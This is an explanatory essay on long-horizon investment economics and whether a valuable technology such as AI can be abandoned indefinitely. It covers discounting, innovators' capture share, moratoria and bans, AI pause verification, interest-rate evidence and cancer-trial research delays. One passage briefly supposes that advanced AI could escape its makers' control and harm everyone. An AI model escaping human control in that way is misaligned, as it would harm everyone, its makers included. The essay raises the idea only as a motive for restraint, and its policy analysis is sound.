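# Long-Horizon Investment and Whether an Economically Valuable Technology Can Be Abandoned Indefinitely

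## What it means to invest over a long horizon and to abandon a technology

Long-horizon investment means spending money now for a return that will come years or decades later, if it comes at all. Fusion reactors and most new medicines require this kind of investment. To abandon a technology is to stop developing or using it. Both subjects are relevant to whether people can decide to do without a technology that promises very large gains, and keep to that decision indefinitely.

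Informed people disagree about whether an economically valuable technology can be abandoned indefinitely, and they argue most over artificial intelligence (AI). In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the incentives to develop AI further are huge "and the momentum appears unstoppable". He was not praising this momentum, and he next asked what would happen if the field succeeded. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) lists promising technologies that governments and firms left unbuilt or dropped, including nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet internet. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but he cautions that many need much more investigation.

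Russell's sentence leans towards technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives do more than choices to determine which technologies are built. Maas's list leans towards the opposite view. But they disagree less than they seem to, because Maas concedes that in some of his cases the people in charge thought the technology unworkable, too costly or redundant. Those cases are weak evidence that people can refuse a technology they want. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "valuable" and "abandon" mean.

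### What a distant payoff is worth today

Economists compare sums that arrive at different times by converting each to its present value, or what it is worth today. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a later payoff counts for less than an earlier one. Resources for the Future's *Discounting 101* calculates present value by dividing the future sum by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years. At 5 percent, $100 due in 10 years is worth about $61 today, because $61 invested at that rate would grow to roughly $100 by then. The same payment due in 30 years is worth only about $23.

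Present value falls exponentially with time, so a small change in the discount rate makes a large difference over long periods. Resources for the Future gives the example of $1,000 due in 200 years, which is worth $2.71 today at a 3 percent rate and $0.39 at 4 percent. Russell's view of AI is based on a similar calculation, which put the present value of success at $13.5 quadrillion.

Discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) tells British officials to remove inflation first and then discount. Its main reasons for discounting are that people prefer benefits sooner and that they will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will mean less to them. In autumn 2026 the British government cut its headline discount rate for public projects from 3.5 to 3 percent (University of York, 2026), which raises the present value of a £100 benefit due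 in thirty years from about £36 to about £41. A private investor instead bases the rate on what the same money could earn elsewhere. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* behind the cut (Freeman and Groom, 2026) distinguishes between deriving the rate from the welfare of society and deriving it from market returns.

For a firm, much of the wait falls between an invention and its first sale as a product, a period that *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) calls the commercialization lag. The paper compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A private firm funded the trial for patients with advanced disease, which took 3 years. The National Cancer Institute funded the trial for patients with early disease, which took 18 years because those patients lived much longer. Money committed for the length of such a lag is called patient capital. Scholars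 have no common definition of it, as *What Is Patient Capital* (2016) notes, but they agree that it spares a company from reacting to every short-term swing in the markets.

### Valuable to whom

A present value is always the value to a particular person or group. The broadest sense of "economically valuable" is value to society. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British manual for judging public projects, includes in this every benefit, cost and risk to people's wellbeing, health and security, as well as financial ones, but only for residents of the United Kingdom.

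The firm that pays to develop a technology looks at a smaller sum, its capture share, which is the part of the technology's total value that goes to the firm. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, models this share for an invention that lowers the cost of making something. The inventor sets a price between the old cost and the new one and keeps the margin, and buyers get the rest of the saving. The margin shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the invention. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total gain in American business outside farming since the Second World War, a figure that the National Bureau of Economic Research reports in *Who Gains from Innovation?*. Their full share is larger, because the estimate counts only profit above the normal return on investment.

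A state that seeks advantage over a rival measures value by what it would have that the rival would lack, so a gain that both enjoy equally may count for nothing.

An invented example shows how widely the three can differ. Suppose a seed company could breed a wheat that needs no fertiliser, at a cost of $4 billion. The present value to farmers and consumers worldwide is $100 billion, so the project is well worth it for society. But farmers can replant the grain they harvest, so the company would sell each of them seed only once. It expects to take in $2 billion, a capture share of 2 percent, and turns the project down because it would lose $2 billion. A government with a hostile neighbour would see no strategic advantage in the wheat either, because the neighbour's farmers would be sowing it within a few seasons. But if that government's own harvest depended on fertiliser that the neighbour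 could cut off, it might pay the whole $4 billion, even if it ignored the benefits to other countries.

A weapon such as a new missile may be worth a great deal to the first state that has it and earn the contractor a decent profit, even though the world as a whole would be better off without it. So when someone says that nobody gives up a valuable technology, it is fair to ask for whom it is valuable.

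### Ways a technology can stop

A technology is dormant when nobody develops it because nobody expects it to be profitable, even though nothing forbids its development. AI came close to this during the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, when funders lost faith in the field. Dormancy does not count as abandoning something valuable, even if the technology later proves very valuable, because nobody at the time turned down a gain they expected. Investment resumes once a cheaper component or a promising result improves the forecast, without any change of principle.

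Restraint, the plainest case of giving up something valuable, is a decision not to develop or use a technology despite expecting to gain from it. Writers define it differently. Maas includes any decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, whatever the motive. The research group AI Impacts is much stricter. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone expected to capture substantial value but held back over harms that would not directly affect them, such as risks to strangers or ethical objections. The project's companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, puts the AI winters under a separate heading for other failures to pursue a profitable technology.

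Under the stricter notion, abandoning a technology means giving up an expected gain. A government that stops work on a reactor because it expects the reactor to explode at home expects no gain, so its decision is ordinary prudence. The same is true of anyone who gives up advanced AI because they believe it would escape its makers' control and harm everyone, including the makers, even if other people think they are giving up a gain.

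Dormancy and restraint are hard to tell apart in a real case, because the technology goes unbuilt in both. Maas thinks observers mostly mistake restraint for dormancy. When a state drops a project over risk or moral concern, people later assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would have raced to build it otherwise. He may be right, but people can also make the opposite mistake, because an official who cancels a failing project has good reason to cite principle. The useful test is what the decision-maker expected at the time and whether the project would have gone ahead without the objection.

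Delay means that a technology and its gains arrive later, which can happen without anyone making a decision about the technology. Maas notes that English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A delay counts as abandonment only if it has no end in sight and somebody who could end it chooses not to.

A moratorium is a declared stop meant to be reviewed or lifted. Biologists agreed on one in 1974 for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, and soon lifted it. A moratorium can also lead to a longer stop. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), gives the example of Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a plan to close every plant. Those who observe a moratorium forgo whatever they would have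 earned while it lasts, which may be a lot or nothing.

A legal ban forbids the technology outright. It too involves a sacrifice only if somebody would otherwise have gone ahead. Regulation can also amount to a ban without being called one. Barnett describes nuclear power in the United States as legal on paper, with capacity essentially flat since 1990, in part because regulators could keep tightening the rules. To the extent that capacity stayed flat because plants were too expensive, the American case is dormancy rather than a ban.

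Know-how can also disappear. Medieval builders could not reproduce the Roman concrete that surrounded them, an example given in Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that something similar could happen to nuclear weapons, because much of what their designers know is tacit, held in practice and not written down. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, and making them again would partly mean inventing them again. Their evidence is the history of how nuclear weapons were developed and spread, together with designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that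 designed the first bombs, because the task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Losing know-how is not in itself abandonment, since it can happen without anyone choosing it, but it can make an earlier decision to abandon a technology much harder to reverse.

A further distinction, which applies to all of these, is whether the abandoned technology has a substitute, meaning another technology that does much the same job at a similar cost. Switching to a substitute keeps most of the abandoned technology's value. The Maastricht article correctly names ozone-depleting aerosols as a technology that society deliberately gave up, but other propellants were available and people kept using spray cans.

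### Research, development and use

People can abandon a technology by ceasing to seek the knowledge behind it, to turn that knowledge into working products, or to use products that already exist. Proposals often blur these distinctions. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous technologies. Maas quotes him as wanting to limit their development, while MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), which rejects Joy's proposal, quotes him as wanting to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Limiting the pursuit of knowledge goes much further, because it would close lines of inquiry before anyone could say what they would yield.

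Most publicly reported decisions to abandon an AI system come late. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines 91 cases between 2016 and 2025, and in 77 of them the system was already in use. About 5 percent were abandoned as proposals and another 5 percent as pilots. The cases come from a public repository of AI incidents, which will miss ideas rejected in internal discussions. They also concern single systems, and an agency can scrap one faulty scoring tool without giving up machine learning.

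*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes limits on training, which produces an AI model from data, on post-training, which adjusts the trained model, and on inference, which means running it. Training and post-training are development, and inference is use. According to the paper, a halt might also have to restrict research that leads to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same AI ability with less computing. The right stage to stop depends on how far development has gone. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, a ban on training comes too late, and the authorities have to control who runs the model.

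### Indefinite and permanent

An indefinite halt has no fixed end date and may or may not last forever, while a permanent halt is never reversed. Barnett's working definition of an indefinite pause is legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than 10 years and have no fixed, predictable expiry.

An open-ended ban that collapses after two years will normally fail the first condition, and a thirty-year ban with an end date written into the law fails the second. The ten years measure how long the technology is delayed, which can be much shorter than how long the ban lasts. If a machine would have arrived in 2035 and a halt that began in 2026 delays it until 2040, the halt has lasted fourteen years but delayed the machine by five. The definition's weakness is that nobody can observe when the machine would have arrived, so two people may agree on every recorded fact and still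 disagree about whether a pause was indefinite in Barnett's sense.

Permanence is even harder to establish, because anyone checking can confirm only that a halt has held so far. *Unravelling the dynamics of technological decline*, a dissertation on the light bulb in the European Union, cloud seeding in the United States and the Soviet Ural computer, starts from the fact that some abandoned technologies return while others do not. People can, however, make a return more difficult. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and the meanings that weapons have for those who hold them, so on this view irreversibility comes in degrees.

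When rivals are involved, a halt also depends on what each expects the other to do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the case of two leading AI powers. A country that stops alone is exposed, and both gain if both stop, yet each still has a reason to advance in secret. No higher authority can compel either of them, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains by keeping it. This requires verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the other is complying, and these must detect a breach while there is still time to respond.

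*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the option of restraining AI, even if most people by then agree that restraint is necessary. Its reasons include the growing number of AI chips in smaller countries and the steady publication of methods for training models on scattered hardware.

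## When a large but distant payoff attracts investment

A technology that nobody will fund does not need to be halted, so how far ahead investors are willing to look matters to the whole dispute. At some discount rates, a very large payoff is enough to attract investment even if it is distant, but at others it is far too little.

### One formula and one very large prize

An investor can estimate what a distant payoff is worth today with a single formula:

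worth today = value × chance of success × capture share ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Value here means what the technology will be worth to everyone, as a lump sum, on the day it arrives. If the result is larger than the cost of development, the project is worth funding. The first three terms multiply the result, but the number of years is an exponent, so after a long enough wait a prize of any fixed size is no longer worth the cost. A prize ten times larger offsets 47 more years of waiting at a discount rate of 5 percent, 24 at 10 percent and 13 at 20 percent.

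Russell estimates that success in AI would be worth $13.5 quadrillion. He supposes that general-purpose AI, systems that quickly learn to do well at any task people can do, brings everyone on Earth to a living standard that only 12 percent of Americans now exceed. World income would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The present value of receiving the extra $674 trillion every year forever is that amount divided by the discount rate, or $13.5 quadrillion at 5 percent. The value falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the gain phases in over ten years, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty.

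Russell correctly remarks that these numbers are far larger than current investment in AI research. But no investor is offered such sums, which are calculated as if the gain began at once, success were certain and whoever paid collected everyone's benefit.

If the gain instead begins in 100 years, it is worth about $103 trillion today at a 5 percent discount rate, still roughly a year of world output. At 10 percent it is worth about $490 billion, and at 20 percent about $41 million. The value falls so steeply because a higher discount rate reduces it twice, once in valuing the endless stream of income and once in discounting for the 100-year wait.

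The table adds the two remaining terms. The project's 1 percent chance of success is an invented figure, and the investor's capture share of 2.2 percent is Nordhaus's estimate for American business.

| Discount rate | Gain to the world, starting now | Gain to the world, starting in 100 years | One investor's expected share, starting in 50 years | One investor's expected share, starting in 100 years |
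|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $22.5 quadrillion | $1.2 quadrillion | $1.1 trillion | $257 billion |
| 5% | $13.5 quadrillion | $103 trillion | $259 billion | $23 billion |
| 10% | $6.7 quadrillion | $490 billion | $12.6 billion | $108 million |
| 20% | $3.4 quadrillion | $41 million | $81 million | $9,000 |

At a discount rate of 3 or 5 percent, an investor could rationally spend billions on a long shot that pays off in the next century, but at 20 percent they should not spend even the price of a used car. A 100-year project breaks even at a rate of about 7.8 percent if it costs $1 billion and about 3.7 percent if it costs $100 billion. A $1 billion project is worth funding at 5 percent if the payoff comes within 164 years, at 10 percent if it comes within 77 years, and at 20 percent only if it comes within 36 years.

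The table overstates the distant payoff because it leaves out ordinary growth before AI arrives. Russell notes that the last tenfold rise in world income per head took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, which works out at about 1.2 percent a year. If that growth continued, income would more than triple in the century before AI arrived, leaving less for AI to add. The yearly gain would be about $495 trillion instead of $674 trillion. This reduction of about a quarter is small compared with the effect of discounting.

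### The chance of success and the date

Nobody knows either of these in advance, and they are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Russell quotes a 1977 interview in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, guessed that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". At a 5 percent discount rate, Russell's prize, the entire gain to humanity, is worth $10.6 quadrillion today if it is five years away and about $343,000 if it is 500 years away.

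With a range of dates that wide, nearly all of the value comes from the early ones. At a 10 percent discount rate, a 1 percent chance that the payoff arrives in ten years is worth over fifty times as much as a 99 percent chance that it arrives in a hundred. Investors who seem patient may therefore be betting on an early payoff. A technology that most experts place far in the future can still attract serious money if some investors think it might come soon.

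Waiting also lowers the chance of success. A funder may go bankrupt or lose interest, and a rival may find something better. A project with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has only a 13 percent chance of surviving a century, even if the science works. An investor can account for this risk by lowering the estimated chance of success or by raising the discount rate, but doing both would count it twice.

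### Which discount rate

For society as a whole, economists usually derive the rate from the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = impatience + aversion to inequality over time × growth

Impatience and growth correspond to the British Treasury's two main reasons for discounting. The aversion term measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. At a value of 1, doubling someone's income halves that benefit, and at a value of 2 it cuts the benefit to a quarter.

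In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply the rule to AI. If impatience is 1 percent and aversion is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real (after-inflation) interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, their threshold for transformative AI, gives a rate of 31 percent, which they call "an unprecedentedly high level".

Russell's own scenario needs less growth than that, but it still implies a discount rate above his 5 percent. If income rises tenfold within twenty years, it grows by about 12 percent a year, and the same settings give a discount rate of 13 percent. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually choose settings equivalent to an aversion between 0.5 and 5. Even the lowest of these implies a rate of 7 percent, and a value of 2 implies 25 percent. At 13 percent, a dollar received in twenty years is worth 9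 cents today, compared with 38 cents at Russell's rate.

This lowers his total less than one might expect, because the high rate lasts only as long as the boom. If income then levelled off, the rule would return the rate to 1 percent, and the endless stream of income after the boom would be worth more than it is at 5 percent. Recalculating the twenty-year version this way gives about $6.4 quadrillion with an aversion of 1, close to Russell's $6.8 quadrillion, but only about $0.8 quadrillion with an aversion of 2. His estimate therefore depends heavily on how much people who are already rich would value more income.

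The Ramsey rule also implies that interest rates should rise before the boom arrives, because people who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and some reason to borrow. Chow and colleagues point out that rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, since they would have no use for savings either. As evidence for the link with growth, they show that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Professional forecasts from 89 countries give similar results. They acknowledge that the bond evidence is suggestive at best, because the periods overlap and the sample is short.

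They also describe how the prediction could fail. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save as a precaution. In their version of the rule with an aversion of 1 and growth of 12 percent, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points would take about 4.5 points off the 13 percent rate. The rate might also not change if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, since a boom that enriched everybody equally would leave them no more satisfied. New goods could have the same effect by giving the rich more to want.

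Long-term real interest rates are far below 13 percent. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year American real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in over twenty years but within the historical range. He took this to mean that markets did not expect explosive growth soon. He added that a milder speed-up, to growth of 5 percent a year, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

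Day-to-day movements in bond prices complicate this reading. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if investors took each advance as a sign of faster growth. The drop was statistically significant only around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields moved the opposite way after the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the overall effect may be smaller.

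In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) study why estimates of the natural real rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around AI releases, although some economists attribute the overall rise to AI. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the remainder a puzzle.

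Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations for the falling yields and say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. In the simplest model, investors react to a new release by expecting slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity. But yields could also fall while growth expectations rise, for instance if AI enriches people who already save a great deal and want somewhere safe to put the money.

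Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes part of the abstract. In the model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent.

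That premium matters more than the safe rate to anyone funding a risky technology, because the expected return has to cover both. Maresca's starting premium of 6 percent plus a 2.75 percent real bond yield comes to nearly 9 percent, already above the 7.8 percent at which the $1 billion, hundred-year project breaks even. In his AI boom scenario, the total would exceed 20 percent, the rate in the bottom row of the table. Very low government bond rates therefore don't show that shareholders have become patient.

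*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. At such rates, spending that much makes sense only if the firms expect much of the return within a decade or two.

### Why the investor keeps so little

The capture share of 2.2 percent is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and it can vary. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), a follow-up, estimated the share separately for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the social return. Drug companies, which have unusually strong patents, do better. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that these companies keep between 2 and 20 percent of the value of their innovations.

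The capture share in the formula should also be somewhat larger than 2.2 percent, because an investor compares the full receipts with the full cost, and Nordhaus left out the normal return. The right-hand columns of the table are therefore too low, though probably not by enough to matter at high discount rates. Raising the capture share from 2.2 to 20 percent offsets 45 more years of waiting at a 5 percent discount rate, but only 12 at 20 percent.

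AI might break the historical pattern. Russell warns that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard general-purpose AI and its benefits. A firm that succeeded would capture a much larger share of the gain than the average inventor has, and so would have a stronger reason to invest. But competition between several firms with similar systems would lower prices and pass most of the gain to customers, as it has with most inventions.

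The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, gave the classic explanations of why private firms spend too little on research. Nelson focused on basic science, whose results are hard to predict and often prove useful in distant fields, so a firm with a narrow range of products can seldom use what it finds. A company that makes adhesives gains little if its chemists discover a principle that helps to treat malaria. Nelson argued that large firms with many lines of business would fund more basic research than specialised ones, because they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected result.

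Arrow treated an invention as a piece of information and argued that markets handle information poorly. Information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so rivals can use it without paying. It is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge its value until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. Research is risky too, and nobody will fully insure a laboratory against failure, because an insured laboratory would have less reason to succeed. Firms that dislike risk therefore turn down projects that society would want, since society can spread the losses over millions of people.

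These arguments would apply even if research paid off immediately. A long wait makes each problem worse, because knowledge has more time to leak and more things can go wrong. Patents are the usual remedy for copying, but they last a fixed number of years, and a slow project may use up most of those years before there is anything to sell.

### Evidence from cancer research

Budish and colleagues set out to measure how much research this discourages. Projects that nobody funds leave no record of how long they would have taken, but for cancer drugs that time can be estimated. A new cancer drug must usually be shown to prolong life, and trials that measure survival take longer when the patients are healthier. The typical survival time for patients with a given cancer is therefore a good guide to how long a drug for them would take to reach the market, whether or not anyone develops one.

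Their model begins with a firm that has just invented a drug. It files for a patent immediately, since waiting would risk losing the invention to a competitor or to a leak. Trials then take L years, and the patent expires T years after filing. A year's delay shrinks the value of a benefit to society by a factor δ, which allows both for ordinary discounting and for the risk that something better replaces the drug. The firm may be more impatient than society, in which case it multiplies δ by a further factor η, which is less than 1. This second factor represents corporate short-termism, the tendency of managers to put quick results ahead of the long-run value of the firm. If the trials succeed with probability p, the firm's effective years of monopoly are

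EML = p × [(ηδ)^L − (ηδ)^T] ÷ (1 − ηδ)

and the drug's effective years of use to society are

ETL = p × δ^L ÷ (1 − δ)

The firm goes ahead if EML times its yearly profit covers the cost of the trials, whereas society would want it to go ahead if ETL times the drug's yearly benefit covers that cost. A longer trial reduces both EML and ETL. Both should fall, because everyone prefers a cure sooner, but EML falls faster, which distorts the firm's decision.

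The two prostate cancer trials, which lasted 3 and 18 years, show how much trial length matters. Suppose δ is 0.95, the patent lasts 20 years and the firm is no more impatient than society. The monopoly then covers 58 percent of the drug's discounted useful life with a 3-year trial, but only 10 percent with an 18-year trial. If the firm is also short-termist, with η at 0.95, the shares drop to 36 and 4 percent. If the trial takes 20 years or more, the monopoly is worth nothing, however good the drug is. If patents began at first sale and firms were as patient as society, the share would be the same for every length of trial.

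To test this, Budish and colleagues matched trials in the National Cancer Institute's registry from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, each defined by a type of cancer and how far it had spread. They counted 17,679 trials for recurrent cancers, which have poor survival prospects, and 11,923 for metastatic cancers, which have spread to other organs. They found 6,083 for localised cancers, where about 70 percent of patients live at least five years, and only 523 aimed at preventing cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials on average, and the pattern was no weaker after adjusting for the number of patients.

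Early cancers might attract fewer trials because their treatment is harder to improve, or because their patients are less eager for new drugs. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints. These are early signs that a treatment works, such as a return to normal blood counts. With surrogates, the length of a trial doesn't depend on how long patients survive. In their sample, 92 percent of approved drugs for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53 percent of those for other cancers. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials.

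Where patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time, the two kinds of cancer had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers had attracted more research for some unrelated reason, such as easier science, they should have had more trials there too. This is the most persuasive part of the paper, because it is hard to think of an explanation unrelated to the wait that fits both this result and the extra research on blood cancers. Budish and colleagues use the same comparison to roughly estimate that each additional year of delay reduces research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

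A government acting for society would also prefer quick projects, so the fact that firms avoid slow ones does not prove that they avoid them too much. The paper therefore compares private and public sponsors. When five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, publicly funded trials fell by about 8.6 percent and privately funded trials by a further 4.4 percent. About 120 trials with a known sponsor ran for more than 20 years, the length of a patent. Public money paid for all but six of them, and the recorded lengths of those six, over 60 years each, are probably typing errors. Each of the six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer depended on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

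The paper's best-known number is its estimate of the cost of the delays. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers. If the others had kept pace, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which amounts to about one extra year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, the loss is roughly 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from $7 billion to $172 billion. Not all of the loss is due to firms being too impatient, because shorter trials would benefit patients even if every firm were as patient as society.

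Budish and colleagues cannot say how much of the distortion comes from patents and how much from short-termism. This matters because starting the patent term at first sale would fix only the part that comes from patents. They concede that earlier evidence on both is thin. Two studies they cite, one by Josh Lerner and one by Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter, found little sign that stronger patents lead to more research. About half of the trials in their data do not list a sponsor, and counting trials gives a small study the same weight as a huge one. Public sponsors may also be filling in where private firms hold back, which would exaggerate the difference between the two, though the difference would still be real.

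Drugs are also an unusual product because a regulator sets how long they must be tested and rivals can copy them cheaply once the patent expires. A firm that can keep its methods secret, or whose lead is hard to overcome, worries less about losing a patent. The findings therefore apply best to technologies that are slow to prove and easy to copy. They also cover waits of only up to about twenty years. If private investment already declines over that period, it is unlikely to be plentiful for projects that take a century.

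### Changing the terms

Each remedy that Budish and colleagues analyse changes a different part of the formula. Surrogate endpoints reduce the number of years. Longer protection for slow projects raises the capture share, and American law already provides some. Since 1984 it has restored up to five years of patent life to some drugs, at half a year for each year in trials, and since 2010 it has given certain biological drugs 12 years of exclusive sales from approval. Subsidies lower the cost that the payoff has to exceed.

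Heart disease drugs show how a shorter wait can attract investment. The Framingham Heart Study, which the American government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol are major risk factors for heart disease. Regulators came to accept both measures as surrogates for heart disease, so a company could show that a drug lowered one of them without waiting to see who had a heart attack. Most of the standard heart drugs, including statins and beta-blockers, reached the market this way. No single company had much reason to pay for the original study, because its competitors would have gained as much from the findings.

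Surrogates can mislead, however. Levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, tend to be higher in men with more extensive prostate cancer, but the protein does not drive the disease, so a drug could lower the level without helping anyone live longer. Investors in other fields face the same danger when they release money each time a project reaches a milestone, since a team can hit its milestones without getting closer to a working product.

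A government can also pay for the slow work itself, and under the formula it can justify spending far more than a private investor because it can count gains it does not capture and use a lower discount rate. At the 3 percent discount rate that Britain now applies to public projects, a 1 percent chance of Russell's prize in 100 years is worth about $11.7 trillion. A private investor who discounts at 10 percent and keeps 2.2 percent of the gain would value the same chance at $108 million. Even a government that counted only its own residents' gains, and expected them to receive 3 percent of the world's gain, could justify spending up to $350 billion.

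## Long projects that were kept going and long projects that were dropped

A long project that has a favourable present value at the outset may still lose its funding, because the sponsor has to decide again with every budget, until the payoff arrives, that it is worth the cost. Over thirty years the sponsor will change leaders several times, and the estimated cost will usually rise.

### How a project survives a long wait

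One way to keep a long project going is to sell a cruder version of the intended product, or some part of it, in the meantime. The company gets an early return and learns from its customers while it works on the rest. The risk is that it shifts its work towards whatever sells, which may lead away from the original goal.

A project with nothing to sell needs a patient funder, usually a state, a foundation or a firm with large profits from another business. Budish and colleagues found that public money paid for nearly every cancer trial that outlasted a patent. Such funding often depends on a few people, so a new minister or chief executive can end it quickly.

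Funders can also release money in stages, paying for a cheap test first and for the expensive work only if the test goes well. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 5 percent chance of a $1.5 billion payoff. The expected payoff is $75 million, so the project loses $25 million on average and isn't worth funding. Now suppose a $5 million study could come first. It has a 1 in 10 chance of raising the odds of success to 50 percent, and otherwise it shows that the project would fail. After a good result, the expected payoff is $750 million, so the funder goes ahead and expects to gain $650 million after paying the $100 million cost. Otherwise the funder stops, having lost only the $5 million. The average gain is a tenth of $650 million, minus the cost of the study, or $60 million.

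The study leaves the overall chance of success at 5 percent and the expected payoff at $75 million, but it cuts the expected cost from $100 million to $15 million, because nine times out of ten the funder never pays for the main project. Any study costing less than $65 million would be worth doing on these terms. But if the study takes five years and the funder discounts at 10 percent, the average gain drops to about $35 million.

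The calculation also assumes that the test shows whether the technology works. If the team could pass it either way, the funder would learn nothing and would lose $30 million on average, $5 million more than without the study. Some projects are also hard to divide. For example, physicists can't run a particle accelerator's experiments in a half-built tunnel.

A funder can't recover money already spent, so at each stage only the remaining cost should be weighed against the expected payoff. If someone had started the $100 million project without a study and had $30 million left to pay, finishing it would make sense even at 5 percent odds, because the expected payoff is $75 million. Some long projects continue for this reason even though they should never have been started.

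### Why a dropped project can come back

A funder who stops a project at one stage usually keeps the option to resume. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses options to explain why firms in general depart from textbook theory. In that theory, a firm invests once the price of its product exceeds its long-run average cost, and shuts down once the price no longer covers its operating costs. Real firms wait until the price is well above long-run average cost before they invest, and then tolerate long periods of losses before they quit.

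Dixit's explanation is that investing and quitting are both costly to reverse and the future is uncertain. A firm that invests can no longer wait to see whether the market holds, and one that quits would have to pay the start-up cost again to profit from a recovery. Because keeping these options open is valuable, the firm delays both entering and leaving.

The gap between the two points can be wide. For example, suppose a plant costs $4 million to open, $1 million a year to run and nothing to close, the interest rate is 2.5 percent, and revenue fluctuates by about 10 percent a year without a trend. An owner who ignored uncertainty would open the plant at a revenue of $1.1 million a year, enough to cover running costs and interest, and close it below $1 million. In Dixit's model, the owner should open only when revenue reaches about $1.47 million and close only when it falls to about $0.77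 million, so an owner who has closed the plant should not reopen it until revenue has nearly doubled.

Between those two levels, whether the plant runs depends on whether it was already running. If a technology lies dormant in this range, its owners stopped at the lower level of value and will return at the higher one, as the developers of supersonic airliners are now trying to do. If the specialists have moved on in the meantime, restarting costs more, so the value has to rise further.

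Research differs from production because a discovery happens only once. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds 1999) models a firm that patents its discovery and immediately sells the patent at the market price. If the market is poor, the firm may do better to stop research and leave the discovery for later, even though continuing would be profitable on average.

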